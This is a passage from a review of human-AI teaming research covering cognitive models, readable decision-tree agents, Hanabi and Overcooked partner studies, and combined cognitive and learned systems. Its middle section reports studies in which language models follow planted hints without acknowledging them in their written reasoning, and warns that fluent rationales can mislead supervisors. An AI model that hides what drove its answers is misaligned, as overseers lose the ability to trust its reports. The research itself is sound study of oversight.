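where d is the difference between the old case and the new one, α is how sensitive the person is to differences, and A is an activation that falls with the memory's age. The probability of a label is its share of the total weight. For example, with α = 2 and the usual decay, a close match (d = 0.1) from 16 seconds ago has a weight of 0.20, and a poorer match (d = 0.5) from 4 seconds ago has 0.18. If they have different labels, the model gives the older case's label 53% of the time.

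The model has one version for each strategy that 20 earlier volunteers described while thinking aloud. Some volunteers added up the scores, while others ignored the explanation and relied on a few measurements that had seemed useful before. When importance scores were on the screen, this second strategy best fit 22% to 35% of sessions, depending on the dataset. Random guessing was the best fit for 14% of participants. An explanation can therefore be correct and visible without affecting a person's prediction.

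Bin Rawshan and colleagues conclude that their model fits people better than standard machine learning models do, and it clearly assigned higher probabilities to the answers people gave. On a measure that also penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the model was only slightly ahead with importance scores (25.8 against 27.0), and a small neural network scored better with attribution scores (25.7 for the model against 21.3). The model is still more useful for finding out why an explanation fails, because its parts correspond to strategies that a tutorial could encourage or discourage. In simulations with the fitted model, the basic method of small changes helped users least of the four scoring methods.

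### A cognitive model as interpreter

The same kind of model can also describe the learned agent. In *Explaining Decisions of a Deep Reinforcement Learner with a Cognitive Architecture* (2018), Somers, Mitsupoulos and colleagues combined a deep RL agent with a cognitive model that examined activity in the agent's network to explain its decisions. In *Cognitive Architectures for Introspecting Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020), the group said it aimed to explain such agents in terms of the concepts people use.

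*Toward a Psychology of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Cognitive Architecture* (Mitsopoulos, Somers and colleagues, 2021) took the idea further by treating both the person and the agent as cognitive models. Since the two models share the same mechanisms, a researcher can compare them to look for differences. In the kitchen, for example, a researcher could fit one IBL model to a person's choices and another to an RL cook's. If only the person's model gives much weight to the partner's latest failure to bring onions, the researcher can say that the person reacts to a single lapse and the agent doesn't.

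This explanation describes the fitted model, but the network chooses the actions. Two sets of parameters can fit the same choices, and the researcher selects which features the model can use. If the network responds to a feature the researcher left out, that feature's influence will appear in the parameters for other features. A designer should therefore treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test it, for instance by making the partner fail once in simulation and observing what the RL cook does.

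### Policies that people can read and edit

A designer can avoid this difficulty by making the policy readable. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) trained Overcooked agents whose policy is a decision tree. Each branch point tests one yes-or-no condition, such as whether the agent is holding an onion, and each end point, or leaf, gives the probabilities of actions such as "get an onion".

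Reinforcement learning adjusts weights in small steps, but a yes-or-no question has no in-between values to adjust. Paleja and colleagues therefore started with soft branch points:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of 13 features of the kitchen, w holds their weights, b is a cut-off and α sets how sharply y moves from 0 to 1. During training, the agent acts using a version of the tree in which each branch point tests a single feature, but the software uses the soft version to calculate how to change the weights. Training worked better with large trees, so the researchers started with 256 leaves and then removed every branch the agent could never reach, such as a branch for holding an onion that comes after a branch for not holding one. This reduced the trees to two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other without changing the agent's behaviour.

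These trees are the actual policies, so they represent the agent's decision rules exactly. But a reader can't always predict the next action, because the leaves contain probabilities for different actions. Paleja and colleagues had found that trees with one fixed action per leaf did not learn to perform as well.

Fifty people, ten in each of five groups, played four rounds in each kitchen. Four groups had the tree agent:

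- The first group could read the tree and edit it after each round.
- The second could read it, while the software retrained it for five minutes after each round.
- The third could read it, but it never changed.
- The fourth had the same unchanging tree but never saw it.

The fifth group played with a neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

The third and fourth groups are the cleanest test of inspection because they differed only in whether people could see the policy. Seeing it brought no measurable benefit, but with ten people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The trees were also so simple that people who never saw them may have worked them out by watching.

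In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored significantly higher than those who could only read it, and they improved over the four rounds. The group whose agent retrained itself also improved, so part of the benefit of editing may come from having an agent that changes at all. In the kitchen where the players had to pass things to each other, no group improved significantly.

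The neural network scored highest. In the second kitchen, it significantly outscored all the tree groups, and where cooperation was optional it beat all but the people who could edit. This doesn't show that readability hurts a team, because the network was the better cook before anyone met it:

| Team in the kitchen with optional cooperation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two hand-written programs that share ingredients | 408 |
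| Two hand-written programs that work separately | 306 |
| Neural network with simulated partners | 295 |
| Tree agent with the simulated partner it trained with | 171 |

Every approach also scored lower than the simple collaborative heuristic in the top row, in which two programs passed onions and tomatoes over a counter to make mixed soups, which are worth more. The comparison is a little unfair to the human teams, since the two programs that scored 408 both knew the plan and never made a mistake. But the trained agents also scored lower with simulated partners, so human error can't fully explain the gap. Paleja and colleagues suspect that training with many incompetent partners teaches an agent to work alone.

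Ratings of the editing screen averaged 58 out of 100 and varied widely. Most participants were engineering students, and those who already knew about decision trees improved more, so a navigator without this background might benefit less. A pilot that has to hold a conversation would also need a much larger tree.

### Whether an LLM's written reasoning drives its actions

An LLM agent can explain each action in plain English before taking it. A designer needs to know whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually led to the action.

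To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask a question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. Acknowledgement was least common for hints presented as the model's own earlier answer (35.5%) or as the user's opinion (53.9%). A synthetic pilot with this habit might descend because the navigator mentioned a preference, but cite only the quality of the photograph in its reasoning.

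Young also counted words that refer to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the private reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the difference as suppression, though final answers are also shorter and may leave out many things. Either way, a partner who sees only the pilot's messages learns less than a designer who can read its reasoning.

Designers may not have the full reasoning either. *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a July 2026 post about tests of 30 models, notes that recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models provide only a summary of it. All 30 models still followed some false hints, and the newest GPT-5.6 models rarely mentioned the ones they followed. Faithfulness scores also depend on which model does the judging. Claude 3 Opus rated the same DeepSeek-R1 reasoning as much less faithful than the newer Claude Opus 4.8 did.

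Hint tests reveal omissions from a model's written reasoning, but they don't show whether the steps it did write affected its answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by altering one step of a correct chain of reasoning, deleting everything after it, and making the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small model, the altered step led to a wrong answer 4% of the time in school mathematics, 22% in a test of general knowledge and 41% in harder reasoning problems. The model depended more on its written steps when it found the task difficult.

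Cases where the answer stayed correct are harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the false step or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu used another language model to tell these cases apart, but the share it classified as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions it was given.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a similar gap among larger models on easy tasks. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the written steps were necessary for the answer. In school mathematics, the share was 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for o4-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

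Agents that have to keep track of a changing situation are closer to a synthetic pilot. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small models to move unlocked files into an archive. Occasional messages reported that a file's lock had changed but not whether the file was now locked, so the agent had to work that out from the history. When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the rule against touching locked files, compared with about 2% when it wrote out its reasoning before each action.

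Mouseli and Moayedi then replaced the agent's reasoning with reasoning written for a history in which one lock was different. The agent acted on the replacement even though its own history contradicted it, so in this task the text did drive the action. Outdated notes could also cause errors. When a note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked and a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B without fresh reasoning moved the file in 31 of 75 cases, compared with 10 when the software had removed the note. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that unfaithful reasoning can be stored in an agent's memory, where it could mislead later decisions in the same way.

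### A sound decision from unsound reasons

In poker, researchers can check separately whether an agent's decision follows from its reasons and whether its action follows from its decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had LLM agents write down their estimated chance of winning, the price of staying in the hand, the rule for choosing, and their decision. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance at 0.42 and the price at 0.167. Its stated rule was to raise if the chance exceeded the price by more than 0.05. The difference was 0.253, but it decided only to call, citing its hand's "marginal strength".

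The agent then did call. Haiku's action contradicted its stated decision only 0.7% of the time. But of the 653 wrong decisions that Wang could analyse, a third came from Haiku misapplying its own rule, and nearly all of these were too cautious. For another model, misapplying its own rule accounted for only 8% of analysable errors. An agent's stated decision can therefore predict its action even when its reasons don't support that decision.

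When Wang used software that guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise", Haiku appeared to contradict itself 26% of the time. Its reasoning often mentioned several options, and the software picked the wrong one. Developers who want to check a teammate automatically should make it state its decision in a fixed format.

Readers also find it hard to tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured a step's importance by its advantage, the same quantity that reinforcement learning uses to score actions:

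advantage = chance of the final answer with the step − chance without it

Researchers estimated the chance that a model would reach its final answer by having it finish its reasoning 50 times from the same point. In one geometry problem, two steps began with a question about a possible error. The first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second identified a wrong sign and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the text identified important steps better than a simple baseline, but far from perfectly. A designer who wants to know which sentence made the synthetic pilot turn would do better to rerun the decision than to trust the most convincing sentence.

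These tests measure different things, so no single figure measures how faithful an LLM's reasoning is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes tests that change the written text from tests that make a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step, and finds that their results are related but asymmetric. An improvement on one kind of test may not carry over to the other.

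### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also examine the network's internal numbers, rather than its text, by training a small model called a probe to predict something from them. Zhang and colleagues used this approach to detect how skilled their kitchen agent's partner was. Jia and Mu trained probes to predict whether a language model would ignore an altered step, correct it or follow it. The probes did much better than always guessing the most common outcome, but their accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75% when the researchers switched to better outcome labels. The 99.9% came from labels that partly reflected the type of alteration.

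Finding information in a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Jia and Mu tested whether it does by shifting the network's internal numbers in the directions their probes had identified. Shifting them in one direction at a time did not reliably change the outcome at any strength. Shifting them in eight directions at once changed the outcome in about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the false step. A probe like this might give a supervisor an early warning, but it would not give the designer a dependable way to correct the agent.

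Circuit tracing, which follows a computation through the network from one part to the next, comes closer to explaining why the agent acted as it did. Jia and Mu describe it as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. It might be worth the effort after a serious accident, but not after every minor error, such as a late turn.

### Debugging, oversight and teamwork

The evidence that inspection helps designers is fairly direct. Mouseli and Moayedi examined 21 unsafe moves that Qwen3-8B made despite reasoning first, and found that in every case the same file's lock had also changed earlier. They suspected that the agent was confusing the two events, so they numbered the announcements, and unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13 out of 75. Wang noticed that cautious phrases accompanied Haiku's misapplied rules and told the model to apply the rule mechanically. Misapplications fell from 13.9%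 of decisions to 6.8%. In both cases, reading the text suggested a cause and an experiment confirmed that the repair worked, which did not require the text to be perfectly faithful.

Oversight is harder, because a supervisor may have to accept or reject an explanation without running an experiment. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, warn that a fluent rationale can make people more willing to accept a recommendation even when the rationale doesn't identify the recommendation's real basis. An ACT-R trace is safer in this respect, because the program generates it from the same steps that produced the action, but the supervisor then has to find the relevant lines.

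The evidence that inspecting an agent helps teamwork is weak. Mirsky and colleagues note that explanations do not consistently improve the joint performance of people and AI. The tree study found no gain from seeing the policy, though people did benefit when they could change it. The wine study suggests that explanations during practice can improve later predictions, but its participants only predicted decisions and never acted alongside the AI. Researchers have also asked people to rate how predictable their partners were in the card game Hanabi, but these ratings do not measure whether people could actually predict their partners.

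A human pilot announces the next action so that the crew can anticipate it, and a synthetic pilot could do the same without exposing its workings. Wang's results suggest that an LLM's announcement would be reliable if the action followed immediately. Promises about later work are riskier, since broken ones accounted for about a third of the failures that Khatua and colleagues examined in CooperBench. ACT-R could also support announcements if the designer wrote a production that reports the next step once the pilot has chosen it. The navigator would then need to read only one line during the mission, and the instructor could read the full trace afterwards.

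## How teams perform and which teammates people prefer

People sometimes dislike a teammate that helps them score well. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards, and the team tries to build five piles, one per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint. A player giving a hint uses one of eight tokens to point out all of the partner's cards of one colour or one number, while a player who discards recovers a token. The game ends early if the team plays three cards that can't be added to a pile. The score is the number of cards in the piles, up to 25.

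Players may communicate only through hints, so they rely on conventions that give a hint more than its literal meaning. If one player has just drawn a card and the other points out that it is red, many people take this as a request to play it immediately. A partner who doesn't know the convention has learned only the colour and might discard the card. Conventions that arise in training can be much harder to guess. Hu and colleagues noted that some of their learned agents used a colour hint to tell the partner to discard the fifth card.

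### A hand-written bot and a learned agent

Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), had 29 people play three games with each of two agents. SmartBot follows fixed rules that include common human conventions. The other agent was trained with Other-Play to avoid private conventions. It held the record for play between agents that had not trained together, so Siu and colleagues expected people to score higher with it and to prefer it. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with, and the order varied.

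Team scores with SmartBot and the learned agent did not differ significantly (p = .709), but participants clearly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and easier to understand, and considered it the better player. One person scored 70 out of a possible 75 over three games with the learned agent and only 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. Mental workload was the only rating that showed no clear difference, and Siu and colleagues report that people often found the learned agent undemanding because they had given up on it. One participant complained after it ignored several hints, "I gave him information and he just throws it away".

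The 19 participants who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent much lower than the ten novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts choose moves by recognising familiar situations, which is difficult with an unpredictable partner. They also note that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot. However, the correlations were similar, at 0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with the learned agent, so this adds little support to their explanation.

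This result doesn't show that people prefer cognitive architectures. SmartBot has none of ACT-R's memory activations, learned utilities or human-like delays, and its rules included conventions that experienced players already used. An ACT-R agent with the same conventions might also have done well. But the usual noise in ACT-R's memory can make an agent act differently in identical situations, so people who value predictability might like it less than SmartBot. The learned agent was also at a disadvantage, because its training rewarded only the score. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, acknowledges that the agent's developers had not designed it for human preferences.

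### Which properties predict preference

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up study with 241 people and eight agents. The table gives each agent's average score with a copy of itself and with other kinds of agents.

| Agent | Type | With a copy | With other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Hand-written | 23.3 | 10.4 |
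| HolmesBot | Hand-written | 20.7 | 6.2 |
| RandomBot | Random legal moves | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Other-Play | Learned | 23.9 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | Learned | 23.1 | 16.1 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | Learned | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | Learned | 23.4 | 14.8 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | Learned | 24.2 | 13.5 |

Any-Play trains an agent with deliberately varied partners. Off-belief learning instead trains agents in levels. A level 1 agent relies only on what the cards and hints literally reveal, without any conventions. A level 2 agent assumes that its partner plays like a level 1 agent, and each higher level builds on the one below.

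Each person played four games with each of two randomly chosen agents, and the first game with each did not count. Participants then answered questions, including whether they trusted the agent, found it predictable and understood its intentions. Siu and colleagues added up six answers to get a teamwork rating. Agents trained with off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings, so people can prefer learned agents to hand-written ones.

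SmartBot and Other-Play received similar ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as consistent with their earlier work, but the 2021 participants clearly preferred SmartBot. The novices in 2021 also rated the two agents similarly, so the new group may have included a smaller share of experienced players.

Siu and colleagues looked for properties that would predict the ratings and could be measured without human participants, to help designers train better partners. The correlations below exclude RandomBot because its extreme values would distort them.

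| Property | Correlation with teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| How closely each move is linked to the partner's previous move | 0.33 |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 |
| Score with separately trained agents of the same kind | 0.23 |
| Variety of pairs of moves and responses | 0.23 |
| Using a move in the same way whatever the situation | −0.22 |
| Score with the human partner | 0.20 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 |
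| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 |
| Score with other kinds of agents | 0.05 (not significant) |

The first five properties predicted the ratings better than the score people achieved with the agent did, but none predicted them well. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings, and one of 0.30 for about 9%. The highest figure also has an advantage, because Siu and colleagues fitted a curve to that property and straight lines to the others.

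They measured the variety of moves by entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₂₀ ln p₂₀)

where p₁ to p₂₀ are the shares of an agent's turns that go to each of the 20 possible moves. An agent that always discarded the same card would have an entropy of 0, and one that used all 20 moves equally often would have an entropy of about 3. The off-belief agents had values of about 2.8, and HolmesBot had the lowest, at 2.56. But RandomBot had the highest value, 2.91, and was the least popular agent. Including it lowers the correlation from 0.30 to −0.09. A designer who simply rewarded variety could therefore make an agent worse.

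A broader problem is that the table compares only seven agents, although 241 people took part. Each agent has a single average for every property except the score with people. The popular off-belief agents also share a training method, so any peculiarity of that method could appear to predict preference.

The evidence about obvious mistakes is more convincing because participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. Of the presses made after the agent played a card, 43% were for a card it should have known was unplayable. Of those made after a discard, 13% were for a card it should have known was playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding such a playable card on one more turn in a hundred would lower the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. But no agent except RandomBot made this mistake on more than about one turn in 200, so the estimate goes beyond the data.

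### Agents that leave room for the partner

People don't always like agents with fixed rules either. Mayer and colleagues compared five hand-written agents in the game where a person and an agent chase moving targets for a joint score. Each of 287 people tried two agents and chose one, once with up to five targets on the screen and once with up to 15. The table shows how often people chose each agent over the other one they tried.

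| Agent | What it does | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Takes the best route for itself | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same and stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit but pauses between targets | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit but prefers low-value targets | 67% | 44% |

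Choosing a considerate agent had little effect on team scores. With few targets, teams scored highest with the Ignorant agent, but those with the Omit agent were close behind. With many targets, Omit teams scored slightly higher, though the difference was not significant. The best way for an agent to be considerate also depended on the number of targets. When targets were scarce, people liked an agent that left the valuable ones to them, but with 15 targets on the screen, that agent wasted time pursuing low-value ones.

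The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted which agent people chose, but neither score did so alone. People preferred agents that scored about as much as they did, and they minded falling behind more than being ahead. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that stole targets they were already chasing. Mayer and colleagues conclude that people want to make a meaningful contribution. With only five agents, however, it is hard to tell whether people wanted equal scores or a partner that kept out of their way.

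Measures of scores and behaviour predicted 62% of people's choices of teammate, while questionnaire ratings predicted more than 80%. The ratings are less useful to a designer because people gave them after playing with the agents, so they may largely express the same opinion as the choice.

### Control over a learned teammate

A learned agent can also become more popular if people can direct it. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained kitchen agents for Overcooked with an adjustable reward:

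r′ = r + ω₁d + ω₂o + ω₃p

Here r is the usual reward of 1 to both players for a delivered soup. The variables d, o and p are 1 if the agent has just delivered a soup, put an onion in a pot or put soup on a plate, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The software draws new weights ω for each training game and gives them to the network as input, so the network learns to behave differently for different weights. With ω₂ at −1, for example, the agent loses 3 points for putting in a soup's three onions, more than it earns from the delivery, so it has an incentive to leave the onions to its partner. During play, a person can set a behaviour to "discourage" (−1), "neutral" (0) or "encourage" (1).

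In the first test, the adjustable agent had every weight set to 0, and the human player could not change them. Fifty-nine people compared it with a self-play agent in five kitchens. In four of them, teams scored higher with the adjustable agent and most people preferred it. The exception was Forced Coordination, where only one chef can do the three rewarded jobs, so changing the weights gave the other chef little useful variety in training.

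In a second experiment, 116 people each played in two kitchens. In each kitchen, they played three rounds with settings they chose, three with random settings they could see, and three with random settings hidden from them. They rated the agent after every round on a 21-step scale. The table shows how much higher they rated the agent when they chose or could see the settings than when the settings were hidden, after adjusting for the team's score.

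| Rating | Visible settings | Settings chosen by the person |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | +1.76 | +2.09 |
| Effective | +0.39 (not significant) | +1.55 |
| Enjoyable | +0.18 (not significant) | +1.39 |

Seeing the settings made the agent more predictable, but only controlling them made it significantly more enjoyable. Control raised enjoyment slightly more than one extra delivered soup did, which raised it by 1.23 steps. Choosing the settings also raised people's expectations, so their ratings depended more on whether the agent obeyed those settings. When McDonald and Gonzalez let participants pick a partner for a final round, most chose the one they could control.

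In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored at least as well. McDonald and Gonzalez take this as a sign that people will sacrifice some performance for predictability. But participants had only three rounds to experiment, so they may not have known which settings worked best, and giving each partner a separate job is a sensible first guess.

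### Good scores without a sense of teamwork

The largest gap between performance and people's impressions appeared in a simulation of a city's emergency services. For *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (2021), McNeese, Schelble and colleagues recruited 60 people online to play as the police, fire or hazardous-materials service. Each incident needed particular vehicles from different services, sometimes in a fixed order. The study compared four kinds of team, with ten teams of each: three people, two people with one RL agent, one person with two RL agents, and RL agents alone. Each team played five five-minute sessions.

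Teams of agents scored highest and all-human teams lowest. The two mixed types scored about the same, and significantly higher than the all-human teams. The mixed teams were also better at getting the right vehicles to an incident in the right order and at nearly the same time, which McNeese and colleagues used to measure shared awareness of the situation.

Yet people felt much less mutual understanding when an agent was on the team. On a scale from 0 to 100, perceived team cognition averaged 74.8 in all-human teams, 43.8 with one agent and 43.0 with two, so nearly all of the drop evidently came with the first agent. McNeese and colleagues put the drop at 58% in their summary, but these averages give about 42%.

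The agents could not use the chat window, which probably explains part of this drop. The questionnaire asked whether teammates listened well and tried to express their opinions, so a silent agent was bound to get low marks. The results therefore don't show how people would rate an agent that could talk. Teams with higher ratings also tended to have lower scores, but this doesn't show that a feeling of mutual understanding harms performance, because all-human teams had the highest ratings and the lowest scores, which alone would produce this pattern.

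The task also suited the agents. Training had rewarded them for sending vehicles quickly to the right incidents, and they received the positions of everything on the map directly as numbers. Chen and colleagues contrast these results with drone studies, in which all-human teams often did better because they coordinated better. An agent that dispatches vehicles very well might still be a poor pilot for a crew that depends on conversation.

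### Practising with software before joining people

*Asynchronous Training of Mixed-Role Human Actors in a Partially-Observable Environment* (Chang, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) measures how well trainees later work with other people, which the ACT-R drone experiment didn't do. Its participants play a version of Overcooked with a waiter and a chef. The waiter knows what the customers want and recommends dishes, but only the chef knows whether the kitchen is running out of potatoes.

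The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Some of the trainee waiters practised for 75 minutes with one of three kinds of chef, without knowing which:

- an experienced human player
- a hand-written agent that followed the waiter's recommendations whenever it could
- an agent that had learned from recordings how human chefs choose dishes

A fourth group had no practice. Every waiter then played three games with each of two human chefs. For waiters who had practised, one chef had a style similar to their practice partner's and the other had a different style.

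During practice, teams with a human chef earned the most in tips. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.13 higher than teams with the hand-written agent and 0.42 higher than teams with the imitation agent. The waiters generally rated both agents below the human chefs. They rated the two agents about equally, with no significant difference, even though teams with the hand-written agent earned more. The groups were small, however, so the study could have missed a modest difference in ratings.

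In the later games with human chefs, the four groups' tips did not differ significantly. Practice with a human chef had no clear benefit over no practice, so the experiment could not establish whether either agent was a good substitute. The analysis of these games included only about 33 waiters, judging by its degrees of freedom. Chang and colleagues suggest that random customers and supplies also added noise, and that the waiters may have learned to depend on replays of the chef's work, which they could watch only during practice. The group without practice was added later, which makes it a weaker baseline than one recruited at the same time as the others.

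### Putting ACT-R to the same test

None of these experiments included an ACT-R agent, and the drone experiment compared its ACT-R pilot only with human pilots. A direct test would give an ACT-R agent and an RL or LLM agent the same role, information and ways to communicate. Both would also need equal knowledge of the partner's conventions, because familiar habits could otherwise give one agent an advantage, as they may have for SmartBot.

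The test would also need more teams than the drone experiment, which had ten crews with each kind of pilot. If scores varied as much as they did then, researchers would need about 40 crews of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a 44-point difference, the gap between synthetic and novice crews in that experiment.

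## Combining cognitive models with learned systems

Designers can combine a cognitive architecture with a learned system, because each can do part of the other's job. An ACT-R model can produce training data for a neural network, or predict a human partner's next move for an agent that works differently. An LLM can take over parts of an architecture that designers used to write by hand.

### Training a network on simulated people

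A network that predicts what a person is about to do needs many examples, and recordings of skilled work take a long time to collect and label. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Big Data Models with Small Data* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2020) describes an example from the US Naval Research Laboratory. In the laboratory's simulation, one person supervises five drones, each flying towards one of five targets, and can redirect a drone if its route crosses a danger zone or another target is closer. The researchers wanted to predict the new target before the person clicked on it, so that the software could highlight it. Ten people produced 200 recordings of the eye movements and clicks that preceded a change of target. Collecting and labelling these took at least 80 hours, or 24 minutes per recording.

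ACT-R made up for the shortage:

1. Trafton and colleagues wrote two models in ACT-R/E, a version of ACT-R for robots. In the planning model, the operator finds a drone that needs redirecting, keeps it in mind while choosing a new target, and only then starts clicking. In the opportunistic model, the operator clicks on the drone first and then looks for somewhere to send it.
2. They ran each model 20,000 times. The noise in ACT-R made the runs differ, and the software logged the simulated eye movements and clicks in the same form as the human recordings. It also labelled them automatically, since the model's goal is always on record.
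3. A network learned from these logs to predict the target from the eye movements and clicks that came before.
4. The researchers tested the network on human recordings.

Guessing the last target the person had looked at was right 30% of the time. A network trained only on human recordings was right 40% of the time, and naive Bayes, a simpler statistical method that works better with little data, was right 55%. Networks trained on a mixture of both ACT-R models beat all of these, and adding the human recordings improved accuracy slightly further. Naive Bayes is the fairer comparison because a deep network is unlikely to learn much from 200 examples. Collecting 20,000 human recordings at 24 minutes each would have taken 8,000 hours.

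This method's weakness is that the network also learns the cognitive model's mistakes. Training on the planning model gave much worse results than training on the opportunistic one, and Trafton and colleagues did not establish why. A designer with only the planning model and no human recordings for testing would not have known anything was wrong.

The same method can provide an RL agent's first training partners. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) propose this in *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* for software that would otherwise annoy real users while it learned the basics. The agent acts, a cognitive model responds as a user might, and the response supplies the reward. In one of their projects, an ACT-R model simulates a motorway driver who is sometimes distracted, and an RL assistant learns to steer only when the driver isn't paying attention. They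 had not yet tested the assistant with people.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with a cognitive model can only be as good as that model, which normally describes an average person. For example, an RL pilot might learn when to remind a navigator of an instruction by practising with an ACT-R navigator. With the usual decay of 0.5, a retrieval threshold of −2 and no noise, the simulated navigator forgets an instruction it has used once after about 55 seconds. By the same equation, a real navigator whose memories decay at a rate of 0.7 would forget it after 17 seconds, so the pilot's reminder would come 38 seconds late. The researchers suggest matching the model's settings to the real user or continuing to train with that user. Continued training would be slow because RL agents need so much experience.

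### A model of the partner inside the agent

An agent can also run a cognitive model of its partner during the mission. The agent updates the model with what the partner has seen and done, and uses the model's predictions to choose its own actions. In *Incorporating Mental Simulation for a More Effective Robotic Teammate* (Kennedy, Bugajska and colleagues, 2008), a robot and a person patrol as guards and must occupy two stations as soon as possible after an alarm. The robot uses ACT-R to simulate which station its teammate will choose, so that they don't both go to the same one.

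The most successful example concerns forgetting. *ACT-R/E* (Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, 2013) describes a robot that listens to a person retelling a memorised story. The robot's model stores a memory marking each part of the story. If something interrupts the storyteller, the activation of these memories falls. When the interruption ends, the model tries to retrieve one. If it fails, the robot predicts that the person has lost their place, and it repeats the last thing they said.

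The researchers first compared the model with 39 people who told the story to another person or a camera, half of them with an interruption. The model came within 3% of the number of times that people needed help. Then 22 new people told the story to the robot, which could offer reminders to 11 of them. It helped everyone in that group who seemed to need it, with few false alarms, and that group rated the robot as more natural and useful than the group without reminders did. The researchers also ran the model on the group without reminders, where it would have helped just over 70% of those in need. With 11 people in each group, the difference between these two results could be due to chance.

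The same laboratory's robots also reason about false beliefs. If a person leaves the room and someone moves an object, the robot simulates the absent person by running its own productions with that person's belief about where the object is. In *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind*, Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton extend this method to unexpected actions. Their robot simulates several versions of the teammate, each with different knowledge or beliefs, and looks for the one that best explains the action.

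In *Cognitive Models as a Computational Correlate of Theory of Mind*, Blaha argues that a machine teammate needs this kind of model because recognising patterns in behaviour lets it react but not anticipate. She also asks when such a model would put a team at a disadvantage. An experiment with IBL agents suggests that a model that predicts poorly may bring no advantage.

Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (2025), had a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, without communicating. If f is the intensity of the fire and d is the distance to the room, the number of people each can rescue is

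medic alone = 70 − 5f − 0.1d

medic with the firefighter = 70 − f − 0.1d

firefighter = 40 − f − 0.05d

When the two rooms are large and identical, with f = 8 and d = 100, the medic rescues 20 people alone and 52 with the firefighter's help, while the firefighter rescues 27 either way. They save 79 people together and 47 apart, so both need to pick the same room. If they share a small room, they run out of people to rescue, so they should split up. In a third type of trial, one room is the better choice for each player whatever the other does.

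The simpler of two instance-based learning (IBL) agents learns which rooms yield rewards and ignores its partner. The other uses a copy of the simpler agent to model its partner. It predicts which room the partner will choose, picks the best response, and then adds the partner's actual choice and the outcome to the copy's memory. In simulations, the best teams paired one agent of each kind, especially when the agents had to split up.

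The advantage disappeared when the agents were paired with people. Each of 194 participants played 90 trials, and the software hid the partner's choices so that people would act like the simpler agent. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the agent that modelled its partner and 0.65 with the one that didn't. Teams averaged 0.54 with a partner that chose at random and 0.86 with an optimal partner, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

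Seow and colleagues traced the failure to the IBL model's predictions. With its default settings, the model correctly predicted at most 65% of people's choices between two rooms, compared with 50% for guessing. Fitting the settings to each person raised accuracy to 80% by the fifteenth trial. In a new simulation, agents with the fitted models did better in the trials where players should split up. But Seow and colleagues had fitted each model to that person's choices from the whole experiment, which an agent would not have during a game. The simulation also used recorded human play, which couldn't react to the agent.

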